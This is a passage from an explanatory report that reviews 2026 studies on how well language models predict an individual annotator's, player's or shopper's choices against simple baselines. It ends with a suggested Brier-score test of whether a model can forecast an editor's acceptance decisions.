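He, Qi and colleagues (2026) came closest to the freelancer's situation in *PERSONAJUDGE*, which simulated individual evaluators. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either answer or neither. Showing models a few of an annotator's past judgements raised their accuracy in predicting new ones from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness and from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness. Another annotator's judgements worked less well, which suggests that the models picked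 up something individual. The gains levelled off after four examples. Adding the annotators' spoken explanations helped most, and the recommended set-up reached 55.8% for helpfulness and 58.1% for harmlessness.

On average, though, the models did no better than always predicting the annotator's most common verdict. When annotators disagreed with the majority, the models predicted their verdict correctly 36–37% of the time. He, Qi and colleagues point out that predicting the majority view would score zero on these cases, but choosing randomly among three verdicts would score 33%.

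Other studies find that simple methods are hard to beat. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) collected 44,226 choices from players of story games, who usually had four options. GPT-5 with a player's history predicted 34.2% of choices correctly, compared with 36.4% for always picking the most popular option and 37.7% for a standard statistical method that learned from all the players. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compared putting a person's choices in a model's prompt with using the same choices to update a statistical estimate. The statistical method was never significantly worse, and on some data sets the model did worse by up to 17 percentage points.

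A longer record may not help much. In *APeB* (2026), which tested shopping assistants, a user's own history worked better than a shuffled one, but adding more of it helped only to a limited extent. A system trained for the task can make better use of the extra data. One such recommender, *DuoLM* (2026), became steadily more accurate as the history grew from one past item to ten.

A freelancer with 40 decisions could therefore give the model five or so of the oldest pieces, with the editor's comments, and ask for the probability that the editor accepted each of the newest 20. To see whether the comments helped, the freelancer could compare the model's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the editor's acceptance rate in the older half, and with the model's score when it gets comments from a different editor in the same field. With 20 decisions, only a large improvement would stand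 out from chance.
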